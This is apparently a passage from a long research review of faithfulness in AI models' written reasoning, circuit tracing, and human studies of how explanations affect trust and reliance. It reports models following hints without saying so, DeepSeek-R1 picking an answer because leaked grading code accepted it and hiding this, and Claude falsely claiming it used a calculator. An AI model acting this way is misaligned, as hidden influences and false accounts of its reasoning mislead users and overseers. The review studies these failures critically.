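The professor's opinion has the highest score in the phrase search and the second lowest from Claude Sonnet 4, probably because models often mention the professor and then argue for the answer as if they had worked it out independently. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 checked for signs that the answer depended on the professor. If a bank's model wrote "the applicant is a woman, but I will consider only her finances" and then refused her because she was a woman,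 the phrase search would count that as acknowledging the influence of her sex.

Users who read only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint, because models mention hints much less often there than in their reasoning. In a simple keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases and found that the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young takes the gap as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and the models weren't asked to list what influenced them.

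*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one such case, in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked about an 87-year-old woman who refused insulin, understanding that she would die without it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly argued that doctors should respect her refusal. But it also noticed that the leaked grading code accepted only one answer, asking a court to appoint a guardian, and it chose that answer. Its visible response defended the choice as prudent and did not mention the code.

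The same post reports tests of 30 models, including ten Claude models, ten GPT models and four Gemini models. All of them still followed some hints. They followed correct hints more often than incorrect ones but were less likely to acknowledge the correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The median gap fell to 19 points when the researchers removed questions that the model sometimes got right without a hint, but all 30 models still showed a gap.

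This may be because a model can usually write a sound argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint, whereas an incorrect answer is harder to justify on its merits. If so, the result is a little worrying for loan applicants, because a model's reasoning might leave out its bias when the applicant also has large debts that make the refusal easy to justify.

The open-weight models acknowledged hints most often. OpenAI's GPT-5 acknowledged them fairly often, but the later GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed. However, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning of the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, so they could not tell whether a hint was missing from the reasoning itself or had been left out of the summary.

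The improvement since 2025 may also be smaller than it looks. Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name, but Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to acknowledge. Scores also depend on which model judges the reasoning. When the Redwood researchers used Claude 3 Opus, an older model, to judge DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the score was close to Anthropic's, but it was much higher when they used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on the same texts. In the insulin case, for example, Opus 4.8 decided that the answer depended on the leaked code, while Claude 3 Opus decided that the model had argued against using it. Nobody has a set of correct verdicts to compare them with, so the exact percentages deserve less confidence than the finding that models often leave out influences on their answers.

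### How a model added 36 and 59

A hint test can show that a model's account of its reasoning leaves something out, but not what the model did instead. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku using a method called circuit tracing.

Neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one usually has several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a more interpretable substitute for much of the network, made of 30 million units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

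They asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The trace showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised addition table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

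The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. According to its reply, it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace had shown a different one. The researchers traced the answer again within this conversation, in case the model had used a different method there, and found the same features.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the model's weights toward whatever internal method gave correct sums. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1.

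The model's account describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the model used a different method. A loan model could likewise write that it refused an applicant because her debts were too high for her income, which could be a sound reason, even if it had reached the decision in another way.

### What tracing adds to a model's own account

Researchers can test whether the trace is accurate by changing the model's features and observing the output. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to supply the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

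Tracing can also distinguish written reasoning that looks much the same on the page. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model problems that required a square root or a cosine:

- For the square root of 0.64, the trace showed the model working out the square root of 64, as its reasoning implied.
- For the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation.
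- In another version, the user said that the final answer should be about 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8.

In the last case, when the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. When they did the same with the square root, the model still got the correct answer. A hint test might have detected the suggestion's influence, but the trace also showed how the model used it.

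These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says, "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do." The readable substitute does not match the original exactly. The method also doesn't show how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, so it can't explain why the model took up the user's suggestion in the first place. The researchers warn that if they searched a model for dangerous reasoning and found none, there would be a significant chance they had missed it.

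A trace is therefore another post-hoc explanation and shares some of the others' problems. The researchers choose which features to group, label the groups by hand and leave out connections that seem unimportant. Other researchers might simplify the same trace differently. Still, experiments can reveal some errors in a trace, whereas the model's remark about carrying the 1 can't be corrected using the remark alone.

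### Which findings outsiders have checked

Anthropic built Claude 3.5 Haiku, developed the tracing method, and chose which examples to publish, so its account of the model is not disinterested. The addition example reflects poorly on Claude's self-knowledge, which is some reason to believe it, but Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its research method works.

Outside researchers have confirmed the main finding of the hint tests many times, since the tests require only a model's reasoning and answers. Young confirmed it on open-weight models, as did *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which reported much worse results for three small models made by Meta and Google. The reasoning from these models left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. The exact rates have been harder to reproduce. *Hint based CoT faithfulness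 evals still mostly work* could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model followed incorrect hints far less often than Anthropic had reported.

The same post corrected a mistake in Anthropic's published safety documents. One document stated that Claude Opus 4 used hints less than earlier models had, and in some settings "essentially not at all". Later documents concluded that such tests no longer worked on recent models. The Redwood tests found that every Claude model still followed hints much more than the documents had indicated. An Anthropic researcher, Fabien Roger, had pointed out the mistake, so it doesn't look like an attempt to hide anything. But readers of the documents would have thought a useful test was obsolete, and outside testing was needed to show that it still worked.

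Outsiders can also use circuit tracing on models whose weights they have. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), an open-source program called circuit-tracer computes the traces, and the website Neuronpedia displays them for selected models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training the readable substitute, and cites a replication by the company Goodfire on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used tracing to study whether the open-weight Qwen-3 models plan ahead. Computing a trace took a minute or two on the largest of these, which has 14 billion parameters.

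This shows that the method works outside Anthropic, but some of the people using it are not fully independent of the company. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* mentions work by Hanna and Ameisen on whether models plan rhymes, and Ameisen also co-wrote the Anthropic study.

Independent research gives better support to the general point that language models don't add by the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues cite several other groups that studied arithmetic in language models with different methods. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each recognise a pattern in the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead found a mechanism that represents numbers as positions on a helix. Outsiders still can't check Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, because they don't have the model's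 weights.

### Whether imperfect reasoning is still useful

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude from findings like these that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint tests do not distinguish an unfaithful account from an incomplete one. A language model does an enormous number of calculations in parallel, and no paragraph could list everything that affected the result, just as people leave things out when they explain their decisions.

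To support this, they ran other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and counted it as having mattered if the model's answer changed. For a small Llama model given a professor's opinion as the hint, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, but for the other two models the figure was mostly under 20%. Another test makes a model unlearn one step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. At least half of the small Llama model's reasoning texts passed, though a text needed only one influential step to pass.

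Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try each question repeatedly. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention it rose to nearly 90% for Google's Gemma model. They take this as evidence that the single attempts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each attempt has a chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

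1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

The chance that a model mentions the hint at least once over repeated attempts reaches 90% when the chance per attempt is only about 13%. A loan applicant gets one letter, so a model that mentioned the real reason in 13% of its letters would not be much use to her. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares.

A hint can affect a model's answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from separating these two effects. They found that reasoning could carry part of the hint's effect even when it did not mention the hint. Such reasoning helps to produce the answer and is not just a story added afterwards, but it can still leave out what the recipient most needs to know. If a loan applicant's sex led the model to dwell on her debts, its reasoning about debts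 would have helped to produce the refusal, but she would not learn from it that a man with the same debts would have got the loan.

These tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined the effects of training a model to score better on one kind of faithfulness test, and found an asymmetric relationship between tests that alter the written reasoning and tests that alter the model's stored knowledge. A developer who advertises "faithful reasoning" should therefore say which test the model passed.

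Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked more closely at which parts of the reasoning matter. They stopped small open-weight Qwen3 models after each step of a mathematical problem and had them finish it 50 times from that point. The importance of a step is

chance of reaching the original answer with the step − chance without it

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake. The two steps read almost alike, but the first made no difference, while the second found a sign error and raised the chance of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but still missed many of them. Du and colleagues then trained a model for this task, and it did fairly well on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on reasoning that ended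 in a right one.

The written reasoning also mattered more on hard problems. On difficult competition questions, almost every response contained at least one step that made a real difference. Fewer responses to easier questions did, often because the model was already likely to give the same answer before it wrote anything. Du and colleagues cite other researchers who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This suggests that written reasoning is a better guide to a long proof or a complicated diagnosis than to the loan applicant's case, because a model could probably estimate her risk from a few figures without writing any reasoning.

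## Experiments on whether explanations lead people to trust the right answers

An accurate explanation can still lead someone to accept a wrong answer, and an inaccurate one may do no harm, so researchers test how explanations affect the people who read them. They show one group an AI system's answers with explanations and another group the answers alone, then compare the results. They usually measure how much people say they trust the system, how often they follow it, or how many of their final decisions are right. These measures can easily diverge. If a persuasive explanation led a loan officer to follow every score a model gave her, she would rely on the model more and probably trust it more, but her decisions would improve only if she had been rejecting good advice before.

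### How closely trust follows explainability

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, averaged the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 3.8% of the variation in trust. If both followed a bell curve, a system with above-average explainability would have a 56% chance of above-average trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

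The correlation varies more between studies than the narrow interval suggests. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Their figures for the spread imply that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. The average therefore combines some settings where explainability hardly mattered to trust with others where it mattered a fair amount.

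The choice of studies is also a weakness. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", which would miss papers that used "interpretability" or "reliance" instead. They found 1,305 papers and kept the 90 that met their statistical requirements. Thirty of these measured trust through interviews, observation and other qualitative methods, which are hard to turn into a correlation. A correlation also doesn't show whether explainability leads to trust or the reverse, since a customer who already trusts her bank may find its letters clearer.

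Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from SHAP, LIME and other explanation methods, with and without a written commentary by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary raised people's trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale and their sense of understanding by 0.35, and both rose in all seven scenarios tested. The experiment did not test whether people actually understood the models better. The commentary also left the models' accuracy unchanged, so a bank could use the same method to raise trust in a bad model.

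### Whether explanations improve decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked at accuracy instead of trust. This meta-analysis covers experiments in which people chose between two options, such as whether a review was genuine, and compares those who saw AI advice with an explanation and those who saw the advice alone. There were 7,706 participants in this comparison. To combine different tasks, Haag expressed each result as

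(average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The pooled effect of adding explanations to advice was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. On a task where scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, explanations would raise the average by about 1.4 points. People who had both advice and explanations beat people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points on the same task, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

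Even the small gain may be exaggerated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or excluding participants after the experiment. The gain was 0.28 in the four studies at high risk but 0.05 in those at low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The kind of explanation didn't make a clear difference. Feature attributions gave a gain of 0.11 and counterfactuals a loss of 0.02, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

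Small average gains are disappointing because performance had plenty of room to improve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

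Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked with an AI on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so people must have overruled the AI too often when it was right. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

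Explanations made no significant difference to the results across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, although in principle they should help people judge which answers to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less effort into studying explanations.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. The results were more favourable to explanations, as people gained more from AI help in the experiments where the AI explained itself. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gain is measured against people working alone, not people given AI advice without an explanation. The experiments with explanations may also have used easier tasks or better models, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.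 Haag's comparison is a more direct test of what an explanation adds.

### Learning when to believe the AI

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined how researchers ran the experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Typically, participants came for a single session, had no practice, and made about 30 decisions without finding out which were right. Only ten of the papers included any conditions that gave this feedback.

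Feedback seemed to matter a great deal when people had explanations. With explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true difference may be zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that people can use explanations well once they have learned from experience which ones go with right answers.

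That is plausible, but none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from conditions with feedback. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time, and the pattern held, which supports the idea a little.

If this is right, explanations will be most useful in jobs where people quickly discover their mistakes. Lending is not one of these jobs, because a default may come years later and nobody finds out which refusals were mistakes. Loan applicants also see only one explanation and get no feedback.

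### Accepting right and wrong answers

An average accuracy score can hide an explanation's effect. If an explanation led people to accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, their accuracy would stay the same even though they relied on the model more. Researchers therefore need to count the right answers people accept separately from the wrong ones.

It also helps to know what people would have decided by themselves. In Casolin, Salim and Newell's *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. This allows two measures of appropriate reliance:

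- **Taking good advice:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Resisting bad advice:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to their own answer.

In a study of 274 people, Casolin and colleagues tested explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or did both. None improved any form of reliance compared with unexplained advice. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong recommendations.

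Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with language models, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each one was correct.

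Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four also saw a different kind of explanation: the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers as a share of all accepted |
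|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". It is highest for the group that saw no explanation, although they write that explanations increased false trust. The confusion comes from mixing up how many wrong answers people accept with what share of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose each group judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. People who saw no explanation would accept about 60 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People who saw an argument for the answer would accept 74 right and 58 wrong, or 44% wrong. They would accept four more wrong answers, but the percentage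 would be lower because they would also accept 14 more right ones.

The last column is useful to someone who has accepted an answer and wonders whether it is wrong, while the column before it is useful to a hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's mistakes its staff will catch. The last column also depends on how often the AI is right, and the AI in this experiment was wrong unusually often. If nine in ten of its answers had been right, the shares in that column would have been about 9% and 8% for the two groups.

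Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. This is partly fair for the one-sided argument, which led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, though accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply a small rise, from about 53% to 55%. People who read the reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as those who read arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% for people who saw no explanation.

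Readers of the arguments for and against were the most sceptical of wrong answers. However, each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could move it by about 10 points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is within that range. The experiment gives a reason to test two-sided explanations on more people, but it doesn't establish that they work.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time. Yet a different model had written the argument, so it was unlikely to show how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, because most of those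 answers were wrong. People's ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor measure of how much it helps them.

A larger, preregistered experiment supports the worry about one-sided explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from a fictional language model. The researchers varied whether each answer was right, included supporting details, and had clickable sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, feel more confident, and feel less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

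Kim and colleagues noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied on the answers with these explanations less than on wrong answers with no explanation, so an explanation with visible faults can help people avoid relying on a wrong answer. As language models become more fluent, their mistakes may contain fewer such clues.

### Explanations written to mislead

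In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) deliberately had a language model write explanations for wrong answers and told it what style of reasoning, evidence and tone to use, whereas Theta's explanations were ordinary output from commercial chatbots. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions, ten with a right AI answer and a valid explanation, and thirty with a wrong answer and a misleading explanation. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

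In about 65% of cases, for right and wrong answers alike, participants gave the explanation as the main reason for their rating. In these cases they rated right answers 4.59 on average and wrong ones 4.53, a difference that could be chance. When they said they had relied on what they already knew, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. So people who relied on the explanation could not tell a sound one from a misleading one, while people who relied on their own knowledge could, at least to some extent.

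Fan and colleagues describe this as manipulation that preserves trust. But no group saw the answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show that the misleading text raised anyone's trust. People who don't know a subject may trust right and wrong answers about equally whatever comes with them, as Palod and colleagues' participants nearly did when they saw only the answers. The comparison between explanation and knowledge isn't randomized either, because people chose which reason to give and presumably cited knowledge when they had some. The experiment does show that reading an explanation did not protect people without that knowledge from trusting wrong answers.

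The most persuasive explanations sounded like an expert's, giving references or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals mostly did worse. Kim and colleagues found that sources made people more careful. The results probably differ because their participants had links to follow, whereas a reference in the middle of a sentence can impress a reader who has no quick way to look it up.

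### An explanation that increased reliance

Some explanations lead people to use an AI system more, and sometimes that greater use is justified. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with a model's help. A control group saw only the model's predictions. Three other groups each also saw one type of explanation: SHAP-style importance scores, an ordinary counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each input instead of a single value. For example, an ordinary counterfactual might be that the model would have valued a house €50,000 lower if its living area had been 95 square metres, while an interval counterfactual might give a range of 90 to 100.

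The experiment had three stages. Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses after seeing the model's prediction and explanation for each. They then estimated another 20 without either, and also guessed what the model would predict. In these two stages, they learned the true price after every estimate. Finally, for 30 more houses, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model. The closer the estimates were to the true prices, the better their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

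People who had seen interval counterfactuals made better estimates in the first stage than the control group, and chose the model significantly more often in the last stage. Importance scores and ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect on either measure. Relying more on the model was probably sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves.

It is less clear that the explanations helped people understand the model better. The interval group was no better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, all the groups relied on the model at similar rates, mostly more than half the time. People who know they are missing information may rely on a model whether or not anyone has explained it.

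Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have abandoned a worse one. An explanation that only made the model look competent could have produced the same result. The interval counterfactuals did better than only the control group, and the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. It is therefore too early to say that a bank should put ranges in its letters instead of single figures.

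### When an explanation makes an answer easy to check

These results make more sense if an explanation helps people mainly by letting them check the answer. Casolin and colleagues describe a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people decide whether to check an AI system's advice by weighing the effort against the risk. If a check would always catch a mistake, it is worthwhile when

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of following wrong advice > cost of checking

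Suppose a loan officer thinks that one score in ten is wrong, and that following a wrong score costs the bank £3,000 on average. Checking is then worth up to £300 a case. If investigating an applicant takes two days and costs £600, it is reasonable for her to follow the score and accept some mistakes. If an explanation cut the work to an hour, it would be reasonable to check every time. But an explanation would be a waste of time if it took an hour to read and didn't make her any better at spotting mistakes.

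According to Casolin and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for this in five studies. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced reliance on wrong advice, and people used explanations more when they stood to gain more from a good result. On this view, people may follow wrong advice because they have roughly judged that checking it isn't worth the effort, not necessarily because they are lazy or overly impressed by technology.

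Fok and Weld, whom Palod and colleagues cite, argue that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either could alone, because few explanations let the person verify that the answer is right. Verification is easy for some kinds of problem. If an AI system's answer is that 8,051 is not a prime number, and its explanation is that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers and be certain, without knowing how the system found them, whether it is honest, or who built it.

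A SHAP chart, by contrast, may correctly show that an applicant's income added 12 points to her estimated risk, but the officer has no list of correct contributions to compare this with, and the true risk is unknown. The chart can still expose some mistakes. If it shows that a large debt raised the estimate, but a letter confirms that the applicant paid it off last year, the officer can see that the model used the wrong data. But the officer can't tell from the chart whether 30% is the right estimate for an applicant whose data are correct.

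This account fits much of the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' study, clickable sources and visible contradictions gave participants an easy way to catch mistakes, but supporting details alone did not. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Since half the answers were wrong, they could expect 12.5 cents per answer by guessing, so solving a problem from a very hard exam was worth only another 12.5 cents. Probably few tried. When participants said they already knew how to solve a problem, they judged 80% of the answers correctly without seeing an explanation.

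The account also suggests why clear explanations aren't enough. The examples in Casolin and colleagues' experiment seemed to make the AI easier to interpret, but people relied on it more when it was wrong. An easily understood example may show what the system responded to without showing whether that was a good basis for its answer.

The studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues looked only at people who followed wrong advice, not at those who rejected right advice. Also, when explanations fail in an experiment, researchers may decide only afterwards that they were hard to check. A fair test would measure beforehand how much effort checking takes, for instance by timing how long people take to verify an answer with and without the explanation, and then predict which explanations will help.

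If the account is right, explanations will help least with the predictions people most want explained, such as that a loan applicant will default or a patient will not recover, because nobody can quickly verify them. An applicant can check narrower things, such as whether the bank used her correct income and applied its stated rule. An explanation that makes those checks easy would be useful, but even if everything checked out, she still might not know whether the prediction about her was right.

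### Trust in the organisation behind the system

Nearly all of these experiments put people in the position of the loan officer. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. A loan applicant mainly trusts or distrusts the bank. She may care whether it would correct a mistake, whether it treats people like her fairly, and whether anyone would listen if she complained. A participant paid a few dollars to judge eight chemistry answers has no reason to consider these questions.

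The participants also had little reason to suspect the people who ran the experiment. Even those who read deliberately misleading explanations were not dealing with a company that would profit from their mistake. Trust in an institution usually grows or fades over years of dealings, and often changes most when something goes wrong. A single half-hour session can measure a first impression, but not whether a customer who liked the bank's explanation would still trust the bank after finding out that it had left out the main reason.

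Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that who built a tool can matter more to trust than how it is explained. Atf and Lewis describe a project by Cech and Wagner in the Aspern district of Vienna, where residents helped to develop a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated detailed information about its data, methods and limitations, but this did not noticeably change their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers had made it, rather than a company looking for profit. This was one local project with no control group, and a carbon calculator doesn't make decisions with serious consequences for its users, such as refusing them a loan. An experiment could test whether the source matters by giving people identical explanations from a university, a bank and a regulator, but it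 would have to follow them for long enough to see how the system's mistakes affected their trust.

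## Surveys, interviews and comparisons of different recipients

Most of the experiments above report an average over all participants, which could hide that an explanation helped loan officers but misled applicants. Researchers can test how much the recipient matters by giving the same explanation to different kinds of people and comparing how they interpret it.

### People with and without training in AI

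*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reported signs that people with technical knowledge of computing understood a system's explanations differently from other people and had a different level of confidence in the system. It proposed showing the same explanation to two groups, such as the engineers and the passengers of a self-driving car. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison between people with and without a background in AI.

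Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. All three made the same moves, and only their commentary differed. One commentary described each move in English and gave a reason for it, and another described the move without a reason. The third listed the robot's learned numerical estimates of how useful each possible action would be, and the robot always took the action with the highest estimate. Participants compared the robots on qualities such as intelligence and understandability, and explained their rankings in writing.

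Both groups trusted the numbers more than they had reason to, and the people with AI training did so more. The groups had different reasons, according to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), which covered an early version of the study. People with AI training assumed they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when it was unclear what the numbers meant. The others took the presence of numbers as a sign of intelligence, even if they could not understand them.

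The numbers were the most faithful of the three explanations because the robot used them to choose its moves. But they did not show why one action scored higher than another, so neither group could learn much about the robot's reasons from them. The commentary that gave reasons was easier to follow, but it came from a method that imitates what a person might say while making the same move.

Ehsan and colleagues also mention an earlier workplace study in which business analysts and data scientists interpreted the same accuracy score differently. The analysts took it to show whether the system was good or bad, while the data scientists wanted to know which kinds of mistake the system made. The robot experiment measured impressions of a game, so it doesn't show that its two groups would have made different decisions in a job.

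### Data scientists reading their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether people who build models have enough technical training to read explanations properly. They interviewed six data scientists about what commonly goes wrong in their work, then built six of these problems into an exercise with census data on incomes. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company did the exercise. Five used SHAP, and six used an inherently interpretable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

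For one problem, the researchers took a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000 and changed their ages to 38, the average age in the data. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. Only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one of the 11 noticed that three job categories with different names were the same. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

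Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One participant using SHAP said, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the charts completely. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it was ready to deploy. One person who saw the rearranged charts wrote that it made "actual sense" that a profile that included being white and married would indicate a high income.

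People given the interpretable model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than people given SHAP. This supports Rudin's case for such models, but their users were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data. The participants had less at stake than they would with a model of their own, and the more experienced ones were less prone to these mistakes. Still, training in AI didn't reliably protect people from a bad explanation, and may have made some of them more confident in it.

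### Experts in the subject

A doctor or a loan officer may know little about AI but a lot about the decision itself. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who analyse overnight sleep recordings. Part of their job is to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

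Each expert marked about three hours of sleep from each of four patients, with suggestions from a neural network. For two patients they saw only the suggestions, and for the other two they also saw the network's confidence and which signals had contributed most to each suggestion. In each pair, they used the network from the start for one patient, and for the other they first marked the recording alone and then used the network to check their work.

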